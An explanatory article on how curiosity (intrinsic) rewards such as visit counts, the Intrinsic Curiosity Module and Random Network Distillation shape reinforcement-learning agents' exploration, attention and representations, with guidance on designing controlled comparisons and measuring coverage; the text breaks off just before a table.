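# How curiosity rewards change what reinforcement-learning agents attend to and represent, and how to inspect the difference

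## Curiosity rewards, and what it means for an agent to attend and represent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Usually the environment supplies the reward to mark success at a task, such as points in a game or +1 at the exit of a maze. This is called extrinsic reward. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also used rewards computed from the agent's own experience, which are high when the agent reaches something new or something it predicted badly. These are called intrinsic or curiosity rewards. "Curiosity" here refers to a term in a formula. Whether a network trained on that term develops anything like a motive is a separate and harder question, and answering it requires looking carefully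 at where the agent goes, which parts of its input affect its choices, and what its networks encode.

### Returns, values and the trouble with rare success

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the last four frames of a game. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, assigns a probability to every available action based on that observation. A policy implemented as a neural network is called a policy network. The environment then produces the next observation and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent observes. For example, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and traps, the screen shows how many keys the player holds but not which doors the player has opened, so some agents keep a memory from step to step.

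The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward. Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 350 steps away adds about 0.03 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the action value, Q(s, a), as the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Many training methods estimate values with a network, then make an action more probable when it led to a higher return than estimated.

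All of this depends on the agent finding some reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom in which the only reward was +1 for reaching a vest. From the farthest starting room, a perfect player needs about 350 steps, and each attempt stopped after 2,100. A standard agent, which explored by occasionally acting at random, never reached the vest from there. Its returns were all zero, so training had no basis for preferring one action to another. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play does occasionally find reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

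### Adding a bonus for rare states

The usual remedy is to add a second reward. In the notation of Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, with β for the weight on curiosity, the total is

r = r_ext + β·r_int

If β is zero, this is an ordinary task agent, and if r_ext is removed, the agent trains on curiosity alone. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the sum defines a different problem from the original. Values and returns now include the bonus, and if the bonus never fades, the trained policy may remain suboptimal for the task.

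The simplest curiosity reward favors rarely visited states. It is r_int = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, even though the state itself hasn't changed. The value estimate therefore has to track a shrinking reward, and a policy saved early in training has been trained on different rewards from one saved at the end. With β = 1 and a task reward of 1, the bonus is as large as the task reward on the first visit but only a tenth of it by the hundredth.

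*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) traces the square root in the bonus to the statistics of estimation. Uncertainty about what an action does in a state shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trials, N, so the bonus roughly tracks the remaining uncertainty. In environments small enough for a table of counts, this bonus gives a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. A bonus that falls as 1/N shrinks too fast for that guarantee.

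A table of visit counts works poorly for images because almost no screen occurs twice, so nearly every count is zero before the visit. Bellemare and colleagues instead fitted a density model, which assigns each screen a probability given the screens so far, and derived a count from how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the "pseudo-count" is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For example, if a screen has made up 9 of 99 screens and then appears again, its probability rises from 1/11 to 1/10, and the formula correctly gives 9. Similar screens share probability, so a screen that has never occurred can still have a pseudo-count above zero. With this bonus the agent learned, within 50 million frames, to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. However, the bonus measures novelty relative to the density model, so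 a different model would reward different screens.

### Paying for prediction errors

Pathak and colleagues replaced counts with prediction. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module consists of three networks that train alongside the policy network, and on each step it works as follows:

1. An encoder φ turns the observation before the action, s, and the observation after it, s′, into feature vectors φ(s) and φ(s′) of 288 numbers each.
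2. An inverse model takes both vectors and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the inverse model and the encoder.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The squared distance between the predicted and the actual φ(s′), times a constant, is the curiosity reward. The same distance trains the forward model, so the reward for a familiar transition falls.

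The policy network is separate from the module. It has its own layers, takes in the same images, and receives only the reward from the module. In the Doom maze, the agent with the module reached the vest in every run when it started in a room 270 steps away, where the standard agent always failed, and in 66% of runs when it started in the farthest room. Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so 66% presumably means two runs out of three.

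A reward that shrinks with familiarity can also run out. The same group trained a policy on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with only a curiosity reward. The policy covered a mean distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 97.5 after more curiosity-only training on that level. The group's explanation is that the agent could not get past one hard point, everything before that point had become predictable, and the policy degenerated because almost no reward was left.

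Random Network Distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, computes a curiosity reward from the current observation x, without using actions or transitions. Two networks take x as input. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output by training on the observations the agent collects. The reward is the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². For example, if the target maps a screen to (1, −2) and the predictor outputs (0.5, −1), the reward is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. After training on that screen and others like it, the predictor might output (0.9, −1.9), which reduces the reward to 0.02. The error works as a novelty signal even if the target's features are meaningless, because networks predict better on inputs that resemble their training data.

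On Montezuma's Revenge, the same training algorithm averaged 2,497 points without a bonus and 8,152 with RND. On Solaris, another hard Atari game, the averages were similar (3,387 without and 3,282 with). When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new seeds instead of five, the results varied widely across seeds, which they attributed partly to early choices, such as whether to go left or right out of the first room. They also saw that once the agent had collected every task reward it could get reliably, it often kept playing around dangerous objects, for instance jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's past experience, which might be why they kept producing a bonus.

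An RND reward is harder to interpret than a count. It is a distance between two network outputs and has no natural unit. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that we can't know in advance how fast it falls with repeated visits, because that depends on how the predictor learns. The reward also differs between states at the beginning of training, as *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes. A high RND reward is still evidence of novelty, but two states with equal rewards need not be equally novel.

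Three other ideas recur in this literature. Information gain is the amount by which a new observation reduces uncertainty about the parameters of a model of the environment. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines which state follows. Skill discovery trains one policy to behave differently under different random labels, and rewards it when a second network can infer the label from the states visited. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts 24 intrinsic rewards into three families and reserves "curiosity" for those built on prediction, though many other papers use the word for all of them.

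### The noisy TV

A known flaw of prediction error as a reward is that it persists when the input is random. If the environment contains a television showing static, a forward model that predicts pixels will get the next frame wrong every time, however long it trains. For a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. An agent rewarded for that error always has a reason to stay and keep flipping. Counting state visits does not help when the input is raw pixels, because every frame of static is a new state and earns the full first-visit bonus.

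The unpredictable input that traps a curious agent, known as a "noisy TV", can be inconspicuous. Burda and colleagues trained a forward-prediction agent on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. The agent ended up oscillating between two rooms, and it averaged 400 points. Near the boundary, the random repeat decided which room would appear next, so the prediction error could never go away. RND avoids this trap because its target is a fixed function of the present screen, and both rooms were familiar. It may not avoid a screen that keeps showing new static, since each new pattern is an input the predictor has not trained on.

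The inverse model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module was meant to address the problem by shaping the features the encoder learns. To infer which action was taken between two frames, the inverse model needs features that change with the action, such as the position of the walls during a turn. Static or leaves in the wind carry no information about the action, so training does not push the encoder to keep them, though it does not push it strongly to discard them either. If φ(s′) leaves them out, they cannot add to the forward model's prediction error. Pathak and colleagues tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's image with white noise. The agent with the full module still achieved a perfect score in the maze. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without noise.

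That test used noise the agent could not influence. If the agent can change the picture itself, a sudden change is strong evidence of which action it took, so training encourages the inverse model to represent it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this case in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a TV in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training. The problem is still open. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much such noise reduces exploration and proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Static should then earn almost no reward, because it never becomes more predictable.

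### Agents trained on curiosity alone

The TV maze was a small part of the large-scale study. The main experiment trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, using only forward-prediction error as the reward. The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it reveals part of the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

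Many of the agents scored anyway. The study's explanation for Breakout is that each brick knocked out makes the remaining pattern less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the opening wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. Designers tend to build games so that making progress also leads to something new. This matters when comparing agents, because in such a game an agent trained on curiosity and one trained on score can behave alike for different reasons. In Pong, however, the rallies grew longer while the score levelled off, and the researchers concluded that the agent was maximising bounces rather than points.

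The study also varied the features in which the forward model made its predictions. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from an inverse model, as in Pathak's design, produced agents that outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Features from a network with random, frozen weights managed 70%, and the inverse-model features beat the random ones in only 55% of games. (The appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) A randomly acting agent is a weak baseline, and most curves average three runs, so the gap between the two kinds of features probably means little. The random features' strong performance is more interesting, because it shows that a curiosity module can redirect behaviour without having learned anything about what is on the screen. These features do not change during training, which gives the forward model a steady target. This setup is easy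 to confuse with RND, which came from several of the same people in the same year. The forward model here predicts the random features of the *next* screen from the present screen and action, while RND's predictor reproduces the random features of the *present* screen.

Learned features did better when agents moved to new levels of a game. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on other levels, using curiosity alone throughout. The early training helped with either kind of feature when the new level looked similar, but only with the inverse-model features when the new level had a night-time colour scheme. The researchers call for more analysis before generalising from this, and two pairs of levels in one game are limited evidence.

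### What "attend" can mean

When researchers say that curiosity changes what an agent attends to, they usually mean sensitivity, or which parts of the input affect the network's output. A researcher can blank out a patch of the screen, record how much the action probabilities change, and repeat this across the image to make a heatmap, or attention map. Each map is for one output, so the same screen may give different maps for the action probabilities, the value estimate, and the curiosity module's prediction error. The prediction-error map shows which pixels produce the curiosity reward, but the policy network may make little use of those pixels.

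Some networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each part of its input and mixes the parts in those proportions. The weights are easy to read out, but they describe only one operation in the middle of the network. Later layers may discard most of the attention layer's output, so a heavily weighted region can have little effect on the action. People nevertheless often present the weights as a picture of what the agent attends to. The Doom, Mario and Atari agents above used convolutional networks, some with a memory, and have no attention weights.

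Gaze is another form of attention, and it is part of the agent's exploration pattern. In the TV maze, the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. An agent that turns towards the television and stays there attends to it in the everyday sense, and an observer can record this without inspecting the network. Gaze does not imply sensitivity, since an agent may face a screen whose pixels hardly influence its next action. In the white-noise test in Doom, gaze could not matter because the noise covered the same region of the image wherever the agent turned. The agent's perfect score there shows that the noise did not spoil its behaviour, but not that its policy network was insensitive to the noise.

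### Whose representation?

A network's representation of an input is its activations at a given layer. An agent with a curiosity reward usually has several networks, and papers do not always specify which network's representations they describe.

The first layers of the policy network act as its own encoder, which the reward affects in two ways. Each training update adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable, and the reward also influences where the agent goes and therefore which images the network trains on. Neither effect guarantees that the policy network encodes novelty, because the counts or prediction errors that define novelty are computed outside it.

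The curiosity module has its own encoder, separate from the policy's, which trains on a different objective or on none. Pathak's module trains its encoder to identify actions, while RND's target network is never trained. In the large-scale study, the policy network and the module's embedding network are easy to confuse because they had identical architectures and took in the same stack of four frames. The study's finding about random and learned features concerns the module. The policy still runs if the module is deleted after training, as it did when Pathak and colleagues tried their Mario policy unchanged on new levels. An agent trained on extrinsic reward alone has no such module, so it has no counterpart to compare with the module's encoder.

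A researcher can also fit a separate model to the data an agent collected, typically a world model that predicts how observations follow from actions. Keller and colleagues do this, and they deliberately prevent their curiosity modules from training the world model. The modules take the world model's internal state as input, but their training signal cannot change its weights, so the curiosity reward affects the world model only through the experience it leads the agent to gather. The policy also acts on the world model's internal state, so its encoder is less clearly separate from the world model than in the Doom and Atari agents. Where the networks are fully separate, a better world model is evidence about the data, and the policy network that gathered those data may encode its input much as one trained on the task does.

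## Setting up a comparison in which only the reward differs

Suppose two agents train in the same maze, one on task reward alone and the other with an added curiosity bonus. A heatmap later shows that doors influence the second agent's choices more than the first's. The bonus is only one possible explanation. The curious agent may have come across more doors, or it may have become better at the maze, and any agent that can get through a locked maze probably has to respond to doors. The heatmap can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researcher has to do that earlier, by controlling what each network trains on.

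### How a bonus changes the policy network

An agent with a curiosity reward visits different places, so its policy network trains on different images. An agent that never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, gets no training on the second. Even a network trained on task reward alone would show the effects of curiosity if a curious agent had collected its training images.

The bonus also changes the network's training signal. Many curiosity experiments use actor-critic methods, in which one output (the actor) gives the action probabilities and another (the critic) estimates the value of the state. For each action, the algorithm computes an advantage, roughly the return that followed minus the critic's estimate, and makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive. If the critic estimates 0.2 and the task return is 0.1, the advantage is −0.1. Adding a curiosity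 return of 0.3 without changing the critic's estimate raises the advantage to +0.2, so the update for the same image and action pushes the weights in the opposite direction. The critic's target also changes, from 0.1 to 0.4.

The critic often shares an encoder with the actor, as it did in the agents of Kayal and colleagues, so the error in predicting future curiosity rewards trains the same layers that the policy uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's loss dominates, a shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the two representations differ when each has its own encoder. In a set of procedurally generated games, separating the encoders left the actor's representation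 with 20% less information about which level the agent was playing, and the critic's with 35% more. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. So in a shared encoder, a curiosity bonus might change the representation mainly through the critic. Giving the actor its own encoder removes most of the critic's influence on the actor's representation, but not all of it, because Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic influences which data the agent collects.

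If the curiosity module uses the policy's encoder instead of its own, the module's loss trains that encoder directly. For example, an inverse model attached to the policy network would train the network's layers to identify actions, even with the curiosity weight β set to zero. Researchers can prevent this by blocking the module's gradients before they reach the encoder, as Keller and colleagues did for their world model. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) instead isolates the effect of the direct loss by keeping the data and rewards fixed and adding only RND's prediction loss.

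Finally, skill can change what an agent attends to and represents, however the agent acquired it. An agent that can jump over the moving skull in Montezuma's Revenge probably uses the skull's position, whether it learned the jump from a curiosity bonus, longer training or human demonstrations. If equally skilled agents trained without a bonus are just as sensitive to the skull, we can learn little about curiosity from that sensitivity.

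### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two agents that share an algorithm, architecture, training budget and environment, and differ only in reward. Kayal and colleagues came close to this design. They added several intrinsic rewards to Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm, and gave every version the same policy architecture, 40 million frames and five seeds. Any networks that a bonus needed sat outside the policy network. (Their skill-discovery agent was an exception, since it trained in two phases.)

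Tuning is harder to match. Kayal and colleagues took β from an earlier study or picked the value with the highest return in a grid search, giving 0.005 for visit counts and 0.05 for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The baseline has no β, so it gets no such search. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues argue in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) that such a search is itself a form of exploration, because the winning settings may be those that happen to steer the agent towards the solution. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same number of trials on another setting, such as the learning rate.

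Even a comparison of perfectly matched agents measures only the total effect of the bonus. It can't separate the effect of the images the agents saw from the effect of their training targets, so some experiments make one agent learn from another's data.

### Learning from another agent's experience

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled the movements of two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted this experiment to Atari agents. The agents estimated the value of every action and usually took the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally acted at random. In each pair, an active agent played and learned as usual. A passive agent started from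 different random weights and trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but played only during testing.

The passive agents generally failed to learn from data that was enough for their active partners to learn from. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, averaged over 57 games. In another version, the researchers froze a copy of a trained agent to generate data and continued training the original on that data. The two began with identical weights, yet the learner's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

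Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to actions that are rare in the data. The network overestimates the values of some of these actions, and a passive learner can't correct the estimates by trying them. Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. The gap also depended on how much of the network was trained passively. When the passive agent reused all the active agent's layers except the last and trained only that one, it performed on par with the active agent, so the actively learned features were good enough and most of the gap came from learning new features passively.

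Two agents with the same reward, architecture and data can still learn very different policies just because one of them was passive. If a researcher trains a task agent passively on a curious agent's data and compares the two, some of the difference will be due to passivity. It is better to compare two passive learners, one with the curiosity bonus and one without. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using passive learners to study how an algorithm affects representations, since any two of them can train on identical data.

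### One learner, several explorers

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept the learner fixed and varied the explorer. Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

1. An explorer acts in the environment with no task reward, and the researcher stores every step.
2. The researcher labels each stored step with the reward it would have earned in some chosen task.
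3. A new agent learns that task from the labelled data without acting.

The labelling makes the comparison clean because it gives learners trained on different explorers' data the same reward function. Yarats and colleagues used nine explorers, including the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, RND and one that acted at random. Each explorer collected a million steps of data in simulated robot bodies. The researchers then trained five learning algorithms on the data with ten seeds.

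On Walker, a two-legged body, data from an explorer that sought out rarely visited regions led to 106% better performance, on average, than data from an agent rewarded only for standing. That average covers standing, walking, running and flipping, so the result is good evidence that narrow data transfer badly, but weaker evidence that curiosity produces better data for any one task. On the new tasks, a mixture with 25% exploratory data did nearly as well as exploratory data alone.

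The best data also depended on the learner. TD3, a standard algorithm, did best on exploratory data, while a variant that penalises departures from the stored actions did best on task data. On a robot arm, the random explorer beat all the others because the others spent too much time with the arm outside the useful workspace. An effect of "curious data" found with one learner and one body may therefore not carry over to another.

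The ExORL datasets are still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 100,000 steps from each of three of the explorers, which it describes as having low, medium and high diversity. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a closer successor to both designs. It uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Chen, Shi and colleagues ran active and passive agents on 31 tasks, with three seeds, and the passive agents again did worse. To test whether the world model caused this, they gave some passive agents an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. The gap became small in one hopping task but stayed large in a four-legged one, so a passive agent's policy can perform worse even when the world model is the same.

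Chen and colleagues also replaced the task agent's data with data from an explorer, which they rewarded when several predictive models disagreed about what would happen next. Passive learners now generally outperformed the explorer, and in some tasks they matched an ordinary task agent. In the two hardest tasks they still did far worse than the task agent, apparently because much of the exploration was irrelevant. Rewarding the explorer for both novelty and task success helped in at least one of these two tasks.

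### Reading a two-by-two experiment

We can combine the two designs by independently varying the reward given to the agent that collects the data and the reward that a second agent learns from. Suppose we use the same test images for each learner and measure what percentage of its policy network's total sensitivity falls on doors. All four learners below are passive, and the numbers are invented.

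| Who collected the data | Learner gets task reward only | Learner gets task reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only agent | 10% | 14% |
| Curious agent | 22% | 34% |

In the first column, the curious agent's data add 12 points when the learner gets only task reward. In the top row, the bonus adds 4 points when the data come from a task-only agent. If the two effects were independent, doing both would give 10 + 12 + 4 = 26%. The actual figure is 34%, so the interaction is 8 points. This might happen if the task-only agent rarely reached a door, leaving few door images for the bonus to act on.

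A matched pair would show only the 24-point gap between 10% and 34%. The table divides this gap into 12 points from the data, 4 from the learning reward and 8 that require both. The effect of adding the bonus to the learning reward therefore depends on the training data. It is 4 points when the network trains on data collected without the bonus, and 12 points (4 + 8) when it trains on data collected with it.

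Using ordinary active agents for the top-left and bottom-right cells would save effort, because they already exist, but it could inflate the interaction. If active learning on its own adds 6 points, those cells would be 16% and 40%, and the interaction would be 40 − 22 − 14 + 16 = 20 points instead of 8.

Interaction estimates are also noisy. If each cell's average has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points, so an interaction of 8 points is only two standard errors from zero. The errors won't be independent if many learners train on one stored dataset, because anything unusual about the run that produced it affects all of them. The researcher needs several datasets from each kind of explorer as well as several learners.

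Most existing work falls in the left-hand column. Schäfer and colleagues, for example, trained one policy on the combined reward to collect data and another on task reward alone to learn from that data, which is the bottom-left cell. In some tasks, the second policy needed up to about 40% less interaction with the environment than standard curiosity agents. In several others it was unstable, which they attributed to the two policies diverging.

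For the top-right cell, the researcher has to compute a bonus for data that a task-only agent collected. Novelty depends on what came before, so the researcher should go through the data in their original order. A count bonus then shrinks with each visit to a state, as it would have during play. With the final counts, every visit to a state would get the same bonus, and the learner would be rewarded for reaching rare states rather than new ones.

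### Comparing two motives inside one network

Some agents allow a comparison without a second network. Burda and colleagues gave their RND agent two value outputs on a shared network, V_E for the extrinsic return and V_I for the curiosity return, and added them to get the total value:

V = V_E + V_I

A critic can estimate extrinsic and curiosity returns separately because a return is a sum of rewards. Burda and colleagues split the return so that they could treat the two parts differently. Extrinsic rewards had a discount factor of 0.999 and stopped counting at the end of a game. Curiosity rewards had a discount factor of 0.99 and carried on into the next game, so that dying during a risky manoeuvre would not cancel the value of novelty the agent might find later. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training groups of agents, still uses this method, computing a separate advantage for each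 kind of reward and adding them. If both kinds have the same discount and the same end point, this gives the same advantage as one critic whose estimate equals the sum of the two separate estimates. In that setting, Burda and colleagues found that one output did slightly better than two.

Having V_E and V_I in one network helps with inspection because the same screen gives a heatmap for each, with the weights and the agent's history held constant. Neither heatmap shows what drives the actions, since the policy trains on the combined advantage.

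The extra output also makes the agent harder to compare with one that lacks it. *When should agents explore?* (2021) points out that a second output can act as an additional learning target, which may change the shared layers even if the policy doesn't use it. One solution is to give the task-only agent the same second output, train that output on the curiosity return, and leave the return out of the policy's advantage.

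*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) put a family of policies into one network. The network takes the curiosity weight β as an input and estimates Q(x, a, β), the value of action a given observation x at that weight. It trained with 32 values of β from 0 to 0.3, and setting the input to 0 turns the curious behaviour off. The policies for β = 0 and β = 0.3 behaved almost identically in the game Q*bert but very differently in Pitfall! and Beam Rider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the β = 0.3 policy got the higher score.

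Three features of this agent complicate a comparison that changes β while keeping the screen the same. The discount factor changes along with β, from 0.997 at β = 0 to 0.99 at β = 0.3, so the curious policy also gives less weight to distant rewards. The network receives the previous curiosity reward as an input, so a probe that finds novelty in its activations may only be recovering that input. And β enters after the convolutional layers, so they respond to a given screen the same way at every β, and any difference in representation must be in the later layers.

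The β = 0 policy is also not a substitute for a task-only agent, because it shares a network with the curiosity-driven policies. In Breakout it averaged 533 points, against 838 for the same base algorithm without curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected interference from features learned for the curiosity reward. They also tried drawing half of each policy's training data from the other policies, which brings the setup closer to the two-by-two design. This slightly reduced average scores on the hard exploration games.

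### Running the comparison

With the design settled, most of the remaining decisions concern which networks to compare and which images to show them.

1. Choose β before looking at any heatmaps, and try several values, including zero. In *Never Give Up*, a maximum β of 0.3 did better on hard exploration games than either 0.2 or 0.5, so the useful range can be narrow. It's worth keeping the agents from the other settings, because a difference in attention that grows steadily with β is more convincing than one that appears at a single value. The scale matters too. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much curiosity returns vary, so their weights can't be compared directly with weights on a raw bonus. Chen and colleagues make the task and exploration weights sum to 1, so more curiosity also means less task reward.

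2. Run several seeds, and count runs, not images. Ten thousand heatmaps from one agent are still evidence about one agent. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. With five runs per group there are 252 ways, and the chance falls to less than 1%.

3. Save checkpoints throughout training. Each should include the curiosity module and any visit counts as well as the policy network, since otherwise nobody can reconstruct what the agent was being rewarded for at that point.

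4. Compare the agents at equal numbers of steps, then again at equal task scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND ended with more than three times PPO's score, so comparing the final networks also compares a weak player with a much stronger one. An earlier RND checkpoint that only matched PPO's final score would remove this difference, though it would also have had less training. Neither comparison is right on its own, and a result that appears in both is much safer. Equal scores can still hide different skills, so it helps to add a third agent that became good without curiosity, for instance by starting some of its attempts near the goal.

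5. Test every agent on one shared set of frames. If the curious agent spends its time near doors and the task agent doesn't, their heatmaps will differ even if the networks are identical. A reasonable set takes equal numbers of frames from each agent and some from a third source, such as a random player, and reports the results for each source separately. A network may respond oddly to places it never trained on, and in that case the difference will be largest on the other agent's frames. Agents with a memory need whole recorded episodes, because their response depends on what came before. Some agents also rescale their input using statistics from their own experience, so that the same screen reaches two networks as different numbers. Burda and colleagues did this for the RND networks but not for the policy.

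6. Test each agent on its own frames too. The shared set shows whether the networks respond differently to the same input, but it may contain many situations that one of the agents would never get into. If doors matter more to the curious agent only on its own frames, the likely explanation is where it goes, and the next step is to measure that directly.

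## Measuring where curious agents go and what they find out

An agent's exploration pattern is the ordered list of states it visited. Researchers summarize this list in a few numbers and pictures, each of which leaves something out. Two agents with the same coverage can divide their time among states very differently, and an agent that observes many different things may learn less about its environment than one that makes a single informative observation.

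### Coverage and visitation entropy

Position coverage is the fraction of reachable positions that the agent has visited at least once. If a maze has 120 reachable floor squares and the agent has stood on 60 of them, its position coverage is 50%. Some environments, such as those in *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin et al., 2026), have one-way moves and cut-off squares. If the total includes squares that no policy can reach from the agent's starting point, even a perfect explorer scores below 100%.

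Observation coverage counts distinct observations rather than positions. In a large empty room, an agent that sees only the squares near it gets the same observation in many positions, so its position coverage can rise while its observation coverage stays flat. Picking up a key changes the agent's view without moving it, so only observation coverage can rise. Kayal and colleagues divide the number of distinct observations by the highest number that any of their agents reached. A score of 1 therefore marks the best agent in the group, and adding an agent with a higher count would lower all the other scores.

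Neither kind of coverage records how often the agent returned to a place. Visitation entropy does. If p(s) is the fraction of all visits that went to state s, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Suppose two agents each make 100 visits to a set of four rooms. The first makes 25 visits to each room, for an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four rooms. The second makes 85 visits to one room and 5 to each of the others, for an entropy of 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits. Both agents cover 100% of the rooms. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of rooms, which is 4 for the first agent and about 1.8 for the second. The entropy would be the same whichever room got the 85 visits, so a heatmap of visits is also useful.

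Coverage also depends on the period over which it is counted. In a maze with four equal rooms, an agent that visits a different room in each attempt covers 25% per attempt but 100% over four attempts. Kayal and colleagues count from the start of training, so their coverage can never fall, even if the agent stops exploring. Curiosity rewards also cover different periods. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lifelong rewards, which compare a transition with everything the agent has experienced, from episodic rewards, which compare it only with the current attempt. An episodic reward gives the agent a reason to revisit the whole maze in every attempt, but lifetime coverage doesn't count repeat visits.

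Counting visits to each state doesn't work in a continuous space, such as a robot's joint angles. Researchers can instead estimate entropy from the distance between each state and its near neighbours, since widely spaced states indicate a spread-out distribution. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) does this with the fourth-nearest neighbour, using 50,500 states per seed. It takes the same number of states from every run and rescales all of them with one shared mean and standard deviation. Without the rescaling, the result would change if an angle were measured in degrees instead of radians.

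### Random actions and low coverage

Policy entropy measures how random the agent's choices are. It applies the same formula to the action probabilities in each state, then averages the results over the states the agent visits. With seven actions, the maximum is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

High policy entropy does not imply wide exploration. In a long corridor where an agent can step left or right, an agent that flips a coin at each step has the maximum policy entropy, 1 bit. After 100 steps it is typically about 10 squares from where it started and has visited about 16 different squares. An agent that always steps right has zero policy entropy and visits 101 squares in the same 100 steps.

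Random choices also waste effort when several actions have the same result, as *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Suppose two of three actions lead to state A and the third leads to state B. Choosing uniformly gives a policy entropy of 1.58 bits, but the agent goes to A two-thirds of the time, so the entropy of the next state is only 0.92 bits. If the agent instead chooses the third action half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, its policy entropy falls to 1.5 bits, but the next-state entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit.

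*Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) reports the same effect in trained agents. In gridworlds with walls, an agent trained for high policy entropy stayed near its starting position and barely reached the other rooms. An agent trained for high state entropy covered more of the gridworld.

### Four curiosity rewards on the same algorithm

Kayal and colleagues used all of these measures except visitation entropy in their comparison of PPO agents. The four rewards were:

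- **Visit counts:** the 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states.
- **Prediction error:** the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.
- **Policy entropy:** a bonus for acting randomly.
- **Skill discovery:** an agent called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which draws one of ten labels at the start of each attempt.

The environments came from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds. Empty is a single room. In FourRooms, the agent and the goal start at random positions, and the agent has to find the goal. In RedBlueDoors, it must open the red door before the blue one. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal, with no reward until the end. The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares, either as a grid encoding, which lists the type, colour and status of the object on each square, or as a 56 × 56 colour image. DIAYN learned only skills for the first 25 million of its 40 million frames,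 then trained on the task for the rest.

With grid encodings, visit counts gave the highest return in all four environments and needed the fewest frames to reach it. Prediction error gave nearly as high a return but needed more frames. The following table gives the average number of frames before an agent found the task reward for the first and third time.

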